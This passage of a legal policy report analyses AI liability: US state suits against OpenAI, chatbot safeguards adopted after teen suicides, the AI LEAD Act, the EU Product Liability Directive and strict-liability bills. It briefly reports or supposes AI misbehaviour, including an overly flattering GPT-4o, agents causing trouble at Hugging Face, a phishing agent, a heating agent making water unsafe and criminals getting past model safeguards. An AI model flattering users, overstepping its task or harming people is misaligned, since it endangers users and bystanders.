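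The states also use OpenAI's safety process as evidence. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse the company of moving from one release to the next without enough safety testing, and of breaking a pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. Some of the evidence comes from OpenAI's disclosures about an incident in which its AI agents caused trouble at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Iowa has a separate claim over the testing of autonomous agents.

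Like SB 53, suits over deception have the drawback of giving a developer a reason to promise less. But SB 53 and consumer law could work well together, because SB 53 requires a large developer to describe its precautions and consumer law punishes it for misleading customers about them.

Besides money, the states want court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, and some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). A court that granted that restriction would impose a process duty broader than anything in SB 53, based on a consumer protection claim. That seems unlikely, because judges usually fit an order to the wrong the plaintiff has proved.

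A settlement is more plausible. In August 2026 Meta settled claims by nearly every state, agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). OpenAI responded to the October suits by pointing to its protections for teenagers and said it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies.

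### What the companies changed

Both companies have added safeguards since the first deaths became public, often within weeks of a lawsuit.

| Date | Change | Context |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Character.AI loses its rating as suitable for 12-year-olds | Six months after Sewell Setzer's death, two months before the suit |
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces a pop-up that directs users to a crisis line | Garcia sues the same week |
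| December 2024 | Character.AI announces a separate model for under-18s | Two Texas families sue the same week |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls | The Raines sued in August |
| October 2025 | OpenAI says it will add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests before release | The Raines amend their complaint the same month |
| November 2025 | Character.AI bars under-18s from open-ended chats | Several suits and government inquiries are under way |
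| January 2026 | OpenAI starts estimating users' ages so that it can apply teen protections | Families have filed many more suits |
| February 2026 | OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o from ChatGPT | OpenAI says few people still use it |
| August 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT for Teens | Florida sued in June |

The timing suggests that the suits mattered. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a list of planned improvements that included parental controls. The Raines had asked for parental controls and age verification. OpenAI later introduced parental controls and began estimating users' ages, which is weaker than verifying them.

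But the companies had other reasons to act. In September 2025, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into seven chatbot companies, and Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate committee. In October, California passed a law requiring companion chatbot operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. When Character.AI announced its ban on open-ended chats for minors that month, it cited news reports and questions from regulators. The lawsuits had prompted some of that attention, so their effect is hard to separate from the effect of press coverage and government pressure.

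Lawsuits did not prompt every change. In April 2025, four months before the Raines sued, OpenAI withdrew an especially flattering version of GPT-4o after users complained. Commercial pressure could also work against safety. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o that August, subscribers who missed it protested, and the company quickly restored their access.

The suits probably made the companies act sooner and focus on teenagers, whose deaths had drawn the most attention. Parental controls and age checks have helped adults less, though several of the coordinated suits concern adults. It is also unclear how well the new protections work. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon, died by suicide in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced parental controls and begun estimating users' ages. According to The San Francisco Focal, his family alleges that he told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts and that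 it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

OpenAI's October 2025 change to its tests is the most interesting one for the choice between regulating process and punishing harm. No statute required those particular tests, and they cover dangers much closer to the families' allegations than SB 53's catastrophic risks are. But OpenAI chose the tests itself and decides what counts as passing. Nobody outside the company can demand to see how it ran them unless another family sues.

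## The AI LEAD Act: declaring AI systems products

Families who bring product claims over chatbots first have to persuade a judge that a chatbot is a product. The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would declare every AI system a product and let injured people sue its developer in federal court. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Durbin, Hawley Introduce Bill Allowing Victims To Sue AI Companies*, Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, compares AI to a toy car, because parents can sue the maker if a defective one injures their child.

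Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced the bill as S.2937 on September 29, 2025. It went to the Judiciary Committee and has stayed there. PRIA's *AI LEAD Act*, a bill-tracking page, lists Peter Welch, a Democrat, and Angus King, an independent, as cosponsors who joined in March 2026. At the end of August, the page showed no votes.

The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when the current Congress ends and Durbin retires. Hawley's calls for AI regulation also put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). He has since introduced a narrower bill with Chris Murphy, a Democrat. It would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

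### Four grounds for a claim

The *AI LEAD Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, gives a claimant four ways to win, all of which require proof of causation. Under two of them, a developer is liable if it failed to take reasonable care, either in designing the system or in providing instructions and warnings. For a design claim, the claimant must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk, unless the developer's design was "manifestly unreasonable". For a warning claim, the developer must have known of the risk or had reason to foresee it. Developers do not have to warn about obvious dangers, but the bill presumes that no danger is obvious to a user under 18.

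The other two grounds don't require carelessness. A developer is liable if the system fails to meet an express warranty, meaning a specific claim or promise the developer made about it. A developer is also liable if it sold or distributed a system that was defective and unreasonably dangerous at the time. This covers foreseeable misuse as well as ordinary use.

The bill doesn't explain what counts as a defect on this last ground. If design flaws count, few claimants would use the careless-design ground, which is harder to prove. A judge might therefore limit strict liability to faults like a corrupted copy of a model. But the bill holds the developer liable even if it "exercised all possible care in the design or distribution" of the system. The 1965 wording this phrase is based on referred to "preparation and sale", so the drafters seem to have added design deliberately. Whether courts count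 design flaws as defects would decide whether the AI LEAD Act is mainly a negligence law or a strict liability law.

The bill defines harm broadly to include financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress. A customer defrauded by an AI sales agent probably has no negligence claim today but could sue under the bill.

### Who can sue, and whom

Individuals can sue, alone or as a class, and so can state attorneys general and the US Attorney General. Only the US Attorney General can seek civil penalties, for which the bill sets no amount. The list of people who may sue doesn't include companies, even though the section on liability refers to harm to a "business or consumer". If an AI agent deleted a shop's customer records, the shop would apparently have to rely on state law.

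Claimants have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. This period does not run while a claimant is under 18 or lacks legal capacity because of a mental illness or intellectual disability.

Under the bill, a company that uses or operates an AI system (a "deployer") is usually not liable for the developer's mistakes. It becomes liable if it substantially modifies the system without the developer's authorisation or intentionally misuses it. It is also liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, though it can then try to recover the money from the developer. This is a useful protection against judgment-proof developers, which have too few assets to pay for the harm they cause. The bill also bars developers and deployers from using their terms of service to waive a user's rights under it.

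The AI LEAD Act would override state law only where the two conflict, and states could give people stronger protection. The bill would also apply to injuries that happened before it passed, as long as the claimant sued afterwards.

### How the development process becomes part of the claim

Durbin and Hawley stress in their one-page summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, that the bill "does not prescribe certain steps" for developers to follow. Vered Horesh of Bria AI, which makes image generators, endorsed the bill for nearly the opposite reason, telling the Judiciary Committee's press office that its greatest value was in "moving beyond punishment after the fact" by creating standards for responsible development.

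The bill's text partly supports Horesh's reading, mainly through its definition of "design". Older product law refers to the usual result of the intended manufacturing process, but this bill refers to the intended *development* process and includes "unexpected skills or behaviors". Design also covers training, testing, auditing, fine-tuning and the choice of training data. A jury judging the design would therefore have to examine how the company built the model. This addresses much of Ramakrishnan's objection that product law could lead jurors to neglect testing.

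The definition also allows claims over harm to cover a model's inputs. Training a medical model on outdated dosing tables could be careless design, but nobody could sue until the model had harmed someone, whereas the plaintiffs in *Bartz* could sue without waiting for such harm.

Because testing is part of the design, a claimant could argue that another month of tests was a reasonable alternative design. They would still have to show that the extra tests would have reduced the risk, which is the difficulty Weil raised about negligence.

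Under the bill, as in the 1998 restatement, a product that violates a safety law is defective, but one that complies can still be found defective. A violation would therefore count for more than it does in many negligence suits. But the product itself must violate the law. SB 53 requires a company to follow its safety framework, so a developer that skipped a promised test could argue that the company broke the law but the model didn't. Legislators who wanted a breach to count would do better to regulate the model itself, for example by requiring it to refuse certain requests.

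A jury could also infer that a defect caused the harm, without identifying the defect, if the incident is of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and other causes don't fully explain it. This is close to the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan wants courts to borrow for AI. The drafting is awkward, though, because the inference applies to careless-design claims and the bill doesn't specify whether a jury may infer the carelessness too.

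### A patient who gets the wrong dose

Suppose a woman takes methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis. Patients with this condition normally take it once a week, and taking it every day can kill them. On the advice of her clinic's app, which runs on a developer's medical-advice model, she takes her weekly dose daily and ends up in hospital with bone marrow damage. The health law firm Hooper Lundy (2025) notes that the AI LEAD Act covers AI used in health care.

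| Ground | What she must prove, besides causation | Records likely to decide it |
|---|---|---|
| Careless design | The developer took too little care, and a reasonable alternative, such as checking doses against a drug database, would have reduced the risk | Dosing tests and their results; sources of training data; internal proposals for a dose check and their cost |
| Inadequate warning | The developer should have foreseen such errors, and a reasonable warning would have reduced the risk | Earlier error reports; the text on her screen |
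| Broken warranty | The developer made a specific claim, such as "we check every dose", and it was false | Advertisements and sales documents; logs showing whether the check ran |
| Unreasonably dangerous defect | The model was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer distributed it | The conversation; a saved copy of the model; error rates |

Her easiest claim is breach of warranty, if the developer made such a promise. Otherwise she will probably rely on the conversation and ask the jury to infer a defect, since a sound medical app doesn't ordinarily recommend a potentially fatal dose. The developer might reply that every model makes occasional mistakes. If the developer kept a copy of the model, experts could ask it the same question thousands of times and count the dangerous answers. Even at an error rate of one in 100,000, an app that answers 10 million dosing questions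 a year would give 100 dangerous answers, which would make it hard to argue against adding an inexpensive dose check.

The judge must dismiss the clinic from the case if the developer is solvent and in court, unless the clinic misused or substantially modified the model. If the developer is bankrupt, the clinic could owe the full amount, so it has a reason to ask about the developer's finances and insurance before buying the model.

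The bill doesn't require the developer to keep any of these records. A court can punish a company that expects a lawsuit and destroys evidence, but that doesn't help if the company never wrote down its test results. EU law deals with this partly through presumptions against the developer.

### Two other drafts

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, proposed a model bill for US states that addresses the missing records. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* would require frontier developers to keep test results, incident reports and logs of model behaviour for at least six years after release. If a developer couldn't produce the records, a court could assume they would have counted against it. This would remove much of the advantage of keeping poor records, at least once somebody is injured.

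FLI's bill, which is separate from its strict liability proposal, keeps each state's existing tests for defects but adds three factors that courts must consider: whether people could realistically monitor and override the model, whether the developer had reasonable safety and security protocols, and whether its testing before release was thorough and independent enough. In a harm claim, courts would therefore examine more of the development process than under the AI LEAD Act. Some of these factors may have little to do with the injury. For example, a developer's failure to guard its weights against theft wouldn't explain a wrong dose of methotrexate. The patient would still have to prove that a defect caused her injury.

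Everyone in the supply chain whose conduct helped cause the harm could be liable for the full amount, which they would then divide among themselves. The patient could collect everything from the clinic if its conduct contributed, even if the developer was solvent. This makes payment more certain, but it is in tension with FLI's own finding that deployers have limited ability to test a model. The bill would at least void contracts that make a clinic cover the developer's liability.

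Senator Marsha Blackburn released a draft bill in March 2026. Her summary of it, *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, includes the AI LEAD Act's four grounds for liability and a separate duty of care. According to Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), chatbot developers would have to use reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm to users, and the Federal Trade Commission would set minimum safeguards. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) says the draft treats a breach as an unfair or deceptive practice, so the Commission could presumably act before anyone was hurt.

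The draft also includes other process duties and liability for inputs. Advanced AI developers that refused to take part in federal evaluations could owe at least $1 million a day, while SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. Training on copyrighted works without permission would no longer be fair use, which would overturn the part of Judge Alsup's ruling that helped Anthropic.

The duty of care may be the hardest part to pass. Blackburn told The Washington Times (2026) that she expected a fight over it but thought the legislation would be ineffective without it. A similar duty helped stall her children's online safety bill in the House after the Senate had passed it 91 to 3.

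### Past harm, small developers and speech

Barnes & Thornburg's *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems* warns that applying the AI LEAD Act to past harm raises concerns about due process and fairness. Durbin and Hawley's section-by-section summary restates this rule but doesn't defend it. The best defence is that the rule would help families whose children have already died. The rule is also constitutionally plausible, because in *Usery v. Turner Elkhorn Mining* (1976) the Supreme Court let Congress make coal companies compensate miners who had left the industry before the law passed.

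But liability for past conduct can't make that conduct safer, and a developer could be strictly liable even if it had been careful by every standard of the time. FLI's rule is better for deterrence. It applies only to harm that occurs after the law takes effect, but includes harm from older models, so developers have a reason to fix or withdraw them.

Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) makes a more general objection, arguing that the bill would set back American AI and the economy. The website Modern Action lists the concern that small companies would struggle to comply. That concern is reasonable because the bill's definition of an AI system has no size threshold. The definition covers almost any software that makes predictions or recommendations, so a student who publishes a free recipe recommender counts as a developer.

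The sponsors reply that the bill lets companies innovate and choose their own methods, and that predictable liability rules help small businesses. This is more convincing for a small business that buys AI than for one that builds it. A clinic can usually get out of the lawsuit, while a three-person startup could face strict liability for a defect it could not realistically have found. Excluding free, non-commercial software from the strict liability ground would protect the student without giving up much safety.

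The sponsors address free speech in the bill's findings, which say the bill sets product liability rules "without implicating expressive speech". Congress can't settle a constitutional question with a finding. Conway had left open in *Garcia* whether a chatbot's output is protected speech, and older cases give developers some support. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia and eating poisonous mushrooms. A federal appeals court refused to treat the information in the book as a product, but it distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools.

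A dosing app is much more like a chart than an encyclopedia, so the methotrexate claim would probably survive. Claims over damage to reputation are more vulnerable. The Supreme Court held in *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974) that states may not impose liability for defamation without fault. If a chatbot falsely tells an employer that a job applicant has a criminal record, the applicant would probably have to prove carelessness, even under the bill's strict liability ground.

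## The EU Product Liability Directive: poor records as a ground for presuming a defect

A developer sued under the AI LEAD Act might be better off if it had not recorded its test results. The European Union's new product liability law reduces that advantage. A judge must presume that an AI system was defective if the developer withholds evidence, or if a defect is likely but too difficult for the injured person to prove. The developer then has to prove that the system was not defective, which is hard without records.

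The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) requires the EU's 27 member states to write its rules into national law by December 9, 2026. It covers products that first go on the market, or into commercial use, after December 8, 2026. The previous directive, from 1985, still applies to older products, but a software update that substantially changes a product can bring it under the new rules.

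Many countries are late in adopting the directive. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia had finished by August, twelve other countries had drafts, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no known progress. Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, passed its law on October 8. As of December 4, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A directive doesn't ordinarily bind private companies until a country adopts it into national law, so an Austrian injured by a new AI product in January may have to rely on the old law, under which it was disputed whether software was a product.

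### A defect, but no fault

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), in the version they approved before publication, settles that dispute by listing software as a product. Under its recitals, which explain the law and guide judges, software counts even if it runs in the cloud, and a company providing an AI system is a manufacturer.

An injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires. Judges consider its foreseeable uses, the needs of its intended users, and its ability to keep learning after release. Thorough testing is therefore not a defence in itself, though the results can help show that the product was safe. An otherwise defective product is still defective if it carries a warning.

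Chatbots are a harder case because the recitals exclude information, such as the content of an e-book, from the definition of a product. A developer could argue that a chatbot's bad advice is also information. The better reading is that the product is the software that produced the advice, but no court has ruled on this. At an April 2026 hearing recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31* (2026), the law professor Christiane Wendehorst urged Germany to state explicitly that software includes digital services, so that the law would cover damage to health from online games and social networks.

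Only individuals can claim compensation, and only for certain kinds of damage:

- death or injury, including medically recognised psychological harm
- damage to property, unless the owner uses it only for work
- the loss or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use for work

If an AI agent deletes a family's photos, the family could recover the cost of restoring them. A customer defrauded by an AI sales agent would have no claim, because the directive excludes purely financial loss, along with discrimination and breaches of privacy. The AI LEAD Act is broader in this respect. But the directive removes the overall cap that countries such as Germany had placed on a manufacturer's liability for injuries, which matters if one model injures thousands of people.

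The directive also partly fills a gap that Ramakrishnan found in American product law, which may not cover a model that a company uses only internally. The directive covers such a model once the company first uses it commercially. If a company builds its app on another developer's defective model, the injured person can sue both for the full amount. When a manufacturer is outside the EU, as most frontier developers are, its importer or authorised representative inside the EU is liable too.

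The main exception is free, open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes an open-source model for free is exempt, but a company that builds the model into a paid app is liable for defects in the model.

### From a disclosure order to a presumption

Article 9 requires the court to order a company to disclose relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal" once the claimant has offered enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the judge can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. The judge can also require the company to present technical material in an understandable form. The company can request evidence from the claimant too, such as the instructions they gave an AI agent.

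Under Article 10 the claimant still has the burden of proof, but the court must presume part of the case in five situations.

| What has to be established | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | Defect | A developer refuses to hand over its test results |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Defect | A system lacks an operating log that the law requires |
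| An obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the damage | Defect | A robot mower drives through a closed glass door |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causal link | A car's braking software is faulty and the car hits the vehicle in front |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect, a causal link or both are likely | Whichever of the two is likely and too hard to prove | A neural network makes a harmful choice that experts can't trace |

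The last presumption is the most important for AI. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of excessive difficulty, and claimants don't have to explain how the AI system works to show this difficulty. They do have to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, so a complicated product and an injury are not enough. Finland and Sweden have proposed a lower threshold for difficulty, according to Reed Smith, although the directive doesn't expressly let countries vary it.

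The company can rebut every presumption. It could show that the mower's owner had disabled the sensors, or that the driver would have hit the vehicle even with perfect brakes. It can also dispute that proof was excessively difficult. In German law, rebutting a legal presumption generally means proving the opposite, so raising doubts isn't enough.

### A lukewarm water tank

Suppose a German company sells an AI agent that controls home heating, and no safety law requires the company to record its tests. In 2027 a customer asks the agent to cut his energy bill. A few weeks later he is in hospital with Legionnaires' disease, a form of pneumonia. The bacteria that cause it multiply in lukewarm water, and a plumber finds them in his hot-water tank, which is at 45°C instead of the usual 60°C. The customer believes the agent turned the tank down, but the company believes he did it himself by hand.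 He sues for €80,000, and the court orders the company to disclose its tests.

Suppose the company kept logs of tests in which its engineers gave the agent the same instruction in 10,000 simulated homes. If the agent never set a tank below 55°C, because a fixed limit in the software prevented it, the logs are strong evidence that the customer turned the tank down, and he will probably lose. But if the agent chose an unsafe temperature in 40 of the homes and the company released it anyway, he can use the logs to prove the defect without much help from a presumption.

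If the company ran a few tests and saved nothing, it has no logs to disclose, and this may not count as a failure to disclose. The explanatory notes to the German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), say that a company only has to disclose evidence it controls. It may have to compile a new document from information it already holds, but it can't compile results that nobody recorded.

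The customer can rely on the presumption for excessively difficult cases instead. The company has updated the agent several times since he fell ill, so his experts can't test the version he used. He finds three other customers who gave the same instruction and ended up with lukewarm water, which makes a defect likely. The judge presumes a defect, and then the causal link too, because Legionnaires' disease is a typical result of a tank that is too cool. The company now has to prove that its agent didn't turn the tank down, but it has no evidence, so it owes €80,000.

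He can't win the case on the missing logs alone. Without the other customers, he might be unable to show that a defect was likely, and the company would avoid liability despite its poor records.

No authority fines the company for missing logs, so they cost it nothing until he falls ill. Suppose they raise its chance of losing a case like this from 20% to 70%, which adds an average of €40,000 to the cost of each case. If keeping good logs costs €100,000 a year, they save money only if the company expects at least three such cases a year. A company with a million customers therefore has a much stronger reason to keep logs than one with a thousand. A company also has to keep its logs for a long time, because people can generally sue for ten years after a product goes on the market, and for up to 25 if an injury is slow to appear.

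### When the law requires the record

The calculation changes if a safety law requires the record. The EU's AI Act, a separate law from 2024, requires high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or in many medical devices, to log events automatically while they operate. Their developers must also prepare technical documentation, including dated and signed test reports, and keep it for ten years.

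If a high-risk system can't log its operation, an injured person has a direct basis for asking a court to presume that it was defective. The directive's recitals give missing logging functions as an example of a broken safety rule. They don't mention missing test reports, and a company could argue that poor paperwork is a failure by the company and not by the product. A company could make the same argument under the AI LEAD Act, but the argument is weaker in the EU because the AI Act lists technical documentation among the requirements that the system itself must meet. The claimant would still have to persuade the judge that the documentation rule was meant to prevent the kind of damage they suffered.

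The AI Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document how they trained and tested their models, including the results of their evaluations. Because this duty applies to the developer, a breach is less likely to make the model itself defective.

The AI Act's high-risk requirements were originally due to start in August 2026 for most systems and in August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Postponing them would also delay this route to a presumption, because a product can't break a requirement that doesn't yet apply to it. The other presumptions don't depend on the AI Act.

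### Honest gaps in the records

Companies object that these rules will punish them for unintentional gaps in their records. At the Bundestag hearing, Julian Kulaga of the German Chamber of Industry and Commerce said that companies would have to spend heavily on documenting what they learn during development to avoid liability. He also warned that a competitor could secretly finance a lawsuit to obtain a company's trade secrets. Rupert Bellinghausen, who spoke for the German Bar Association and defends companies in such cases, gave the example of an artificial hip that fails in someone who runs marathons. The manufacturer may find it very hard to prove that running caused the failure, and may settle a weak claim to avoid the cost of fighting it.

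Felix Methmann of the Federation of German Consumer Organisations replied that manufacturers hold almost all the decisive knowledge about complex digital products. An injured person can't test last year's version of a model, but its developer could have saved a copy. Even Bellinghausen accepted that claimants need some help in AI cases, because consumers can't look inside the technology.

Methmann's argument is stronger for AI than for artificial hips, because an engineer can examine a broken hip after a surgeon removes it, whereas a developer may replace a model on its servers overnight. The directive also protects honest companies better than the objection suggests, since a company with incomplete records loses only if the claimant has other evidence and the company can't rebut it. Small developers will still sometimes lose cases they would have won with better records, but they are better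 placed than their customers to prevent this.

The German government expects court-ordered disclosure to cost the country's companies only about €26,000 a year in total. It expects no other compliance costs, which seems optimistic if Kulaga is right that companies will document much more of their development work.

A more serious weakness is that the directive can treat a developer that never recorded its tests better than one that recorded them and refuses to disclose them. The refusal immediately creates a presumption of defect, while a missing record helps the claimant only if there is other evidence. The record-keeping duty in the Future of Life Institute's model bill would largely avoid this problem.

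### Defects that nobody could have found

Under the development risk defence, a company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so the company can't rely on its own ignorance. For a product it still controls, such as a model on its own servers, later knowledge counts too. A developer that releases a model in 2027 and ignores a new testing method published in 2028 could lose the defence for injuries after that.

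The heating company couldn't use this defence, because any engineer could have simulated a water tank. An AI developer would have a stronger case if its model behaved dangerously only after a rare sequence of words that no known method could have found. The developer would still need evidence of which methods existed and what they could detect, so good test records would help here too.

Courts should reject any argument by developers that defects in large models are undiscoverable because nobody fully understands why the models behave as they do. The defence depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, and a test can reveal that a model gives dangerous answers even if nobody can explain why. According to the recitals, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour also remains liable for harm. This is hard to reconcile with the defence in the rare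 cases where no test would have revealed the defect, and the EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide which prevails.

Countries can restrict the defence. Finland will continue to exclude it altogether, according to Reed Smith. Germany excludes it for genetically engineered products but not for AI. Someone injured by an undiscoverable flaw in an AI model could therefore win a case in Finland that they would lose in Germany.

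### The AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, alongside the new product liability rules, the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive to help people who sue for carelessness. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Courts could also have presumed that a company's fault led to the AI system's harmful output. *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability* (2023) explains that the claimant would still have had to prove the fault, but would only have had to show that the causal link was "reasonably likely".

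The proposal would have tied liability closely to process. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022) criticises it because judges would have examined whether a company followed the prescribed standards rather than how its algorithm caused the harm. The disclosure rule would not have covered source code or audit logs, which claimants often need to prove causation.

The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the Parliament and the member states, according to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026). Critics considered the proposal unnecessary because the EU had just adopted the AI Act and new product liability rules and had not yet seen how they worked. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament responsible for the proposal, argued that dropping it would leave people with a patchwork of national rules and mainly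 benefit large technology companies.

The critics are largely right about physical injuries, because the Product Liability Directive offers similar help without requiring proof of fault. Voss's argument is stronger for the losses that directive leaves out. If a hiring system rejects a qualified applicant because of her ethnicity, the directive's presumptions won't help her, however poor the developer's records are. She has to rely on national law and other EU rules, such as those on discrimination and data protection.

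## Proposals to make developers pay for catastrophic harm without proof of fault

Under the EU directive, an injured person has to establish a defect, though a judge can presume one. Some American proposals would drop that requirement for the worst harms. A developer whose model caused a catastrophe would have to pay regardless of how well it had tested the model, or whether it had tested it at all.

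The purest example is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures. It is separate from the institute's product liability bill.

### What the model bill covers

The bill declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity. It applies to companies that have carried out a training run of more than 10^26 operations and control a general-purpose model capable of causing a catastrophe. Any one of these counts as catastrophic harm:

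- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within 12 months

For harms that killed 100 or more people, SB 3444 would have ended most claims, while FLI's bill would make them easier to win. In the earlier example, a company tested its model only in English before terrorists used it to kill 150 people. Under FLI's bill, the families would have to prove that the model caused the deaths, but not that the testing was careless. The company would owe $750 million even if it had tested the model in every language.

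The company might still argue that the terrorists, not the model, caused the deaths. The Future of Life Institute clearly wants the bill to cover such cases, since its summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), lists help with a bioweapon as an example. But the bill has no clause on criminal misuse of a model that the developer hosts itself, and it should have one.

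The bill does rule out some other defences. A developer can't escape liability by arguing that its model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. California adopted a similar rule for civil suits in 2025. The bill also prevents developers from using contracts to make their customers cover the cost.

A developer that publishes its weights would be liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe that the model or a modified version causes. Developers would therefore have less reason to publish weights just to make harm harder to trace, although victims would still have to show which model was involved. A startup that stripped the safeguards from a downloaded model would be exempt unless it was itself a frontier developer, but its victims could still sue it for negligence.

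Deaths and injuries from all of a developer's models over 12 months count together towards the threshold. If a company's chatbots caused 100 suicides in a year, each family could sue without proving fault. But a family would apparently have to prove that the company's models had caused the other 99 deaths too, and the bill provides no method for counting them.

### Rhode Island's bill and the CLAIM Act

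SB 358, a Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, would apply to much smaller harms, in cases like that of Weil's phishing agent. Weil explains that the victims would have to prove that the agent's conduct would have been a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then be liable, however careful it had been.

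Many torts depend on a state of mind. Fraud, for example, requires an intention to deceive, and it is debatable whether an AI agent can intend anything. Under SB 358, if a jury would infer that a person who sent the same emails as the agent meant to deceive, it should presume that the agent did too, unless the developer proves otherwise.

In Congress, Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on October 7, 2026. The draft concerns harm caused by AI agents, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. That aim fits Weil's concern for bystanders but doesn't require strict liability, because Congress could also help third parties by extending the duty of care to financial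 losses or by making developers prove that they were careful.

In March 2026, the White House recommended that states not hold developers liable for unlawful use of their models by other people (Tran, 2026, *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability*). A federal law barring states from doing so would probably defeat the 150 families' claims under a state version of FLI's bill.

The administration supports liability under existing law. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, think such liability would work better than new safety rules. But legal experts doubt that existing law is strong enough, and few precedents show who has to pay when an AI agent causes harm.

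### Failures that no known precaution would prevent

The main argument for strict liability depends on the claim, which Weil makes in *Your AI Breaks It?*, that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe. Suppose OpenAI puts a model through all the standard safety training and tests, and a criminal then gets around the safeguards and uses the model to run a huge internet scam. Weil expects a court would find no negligence, even if OpenAI's engineers had known the safeguards would probably fail.

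Strict liability would make OpenAI pay even if no one proved it was at fault. Before releasing the model, it would have to weigh the likely earnings against the likely harm, and if the harm was greater, it could wait for safety techniques to improve. Weil thinks developers are much better placed than regulators to make this judgment. He also argues that legislators can adopt strict liability without first agreeing on how dangerous AI is, because what a developer pays depends on the injuries its models actually cause.

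In a letter during the debate over SB 1047, Anthropic proposed a standard closer to negligence. A developer would share liability for a catastrophe if its safety protocol fell short of best practices and that shortfall contributed to the catastrophe. But Anthropic also described AI safety in the letter as a "nascent field" in which best practices were still a matter of research. Weil replied that following the best practices of the day shouldn't excuse a company if those practices may not be good enough.

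American courts already accept this reasoning for some activities. They generally impose strict liability on an activity if it is uncommon and remains highly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Richard Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because ordinary care could have prevented the leak. He explained that strict liability is useful when care isn't enough, since it gives a company a reason to move the activity elsewhere or do less of it.

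If Weil is right about the technology, frontier AI fits this description fairly well. But no court has yet applied the rule to it, and judges may hesitate because experts still disagree about how likely an AI catastrophe is. Explosives, by contrast, had killed people in obvious ways before courts made blasters strictly liable. FLI's bill would take the decision about AI away from judges.

### Whether negligence covers the decision to release

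Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a model can itself be negligent if the developer knows the model is still very dangerous even with every available safeguard. He bases this argument on *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a Pennsylvania ruling about a diet drug linked to a fatal lung disease.

*Lance* supports the principle, but only for a drug too harmful for anyone to use. A general-purpose model helps millions of people with harmless tasks, so a judge could easily treat it differently. Any claim that courts will extend the ruling to AI is a prediction.

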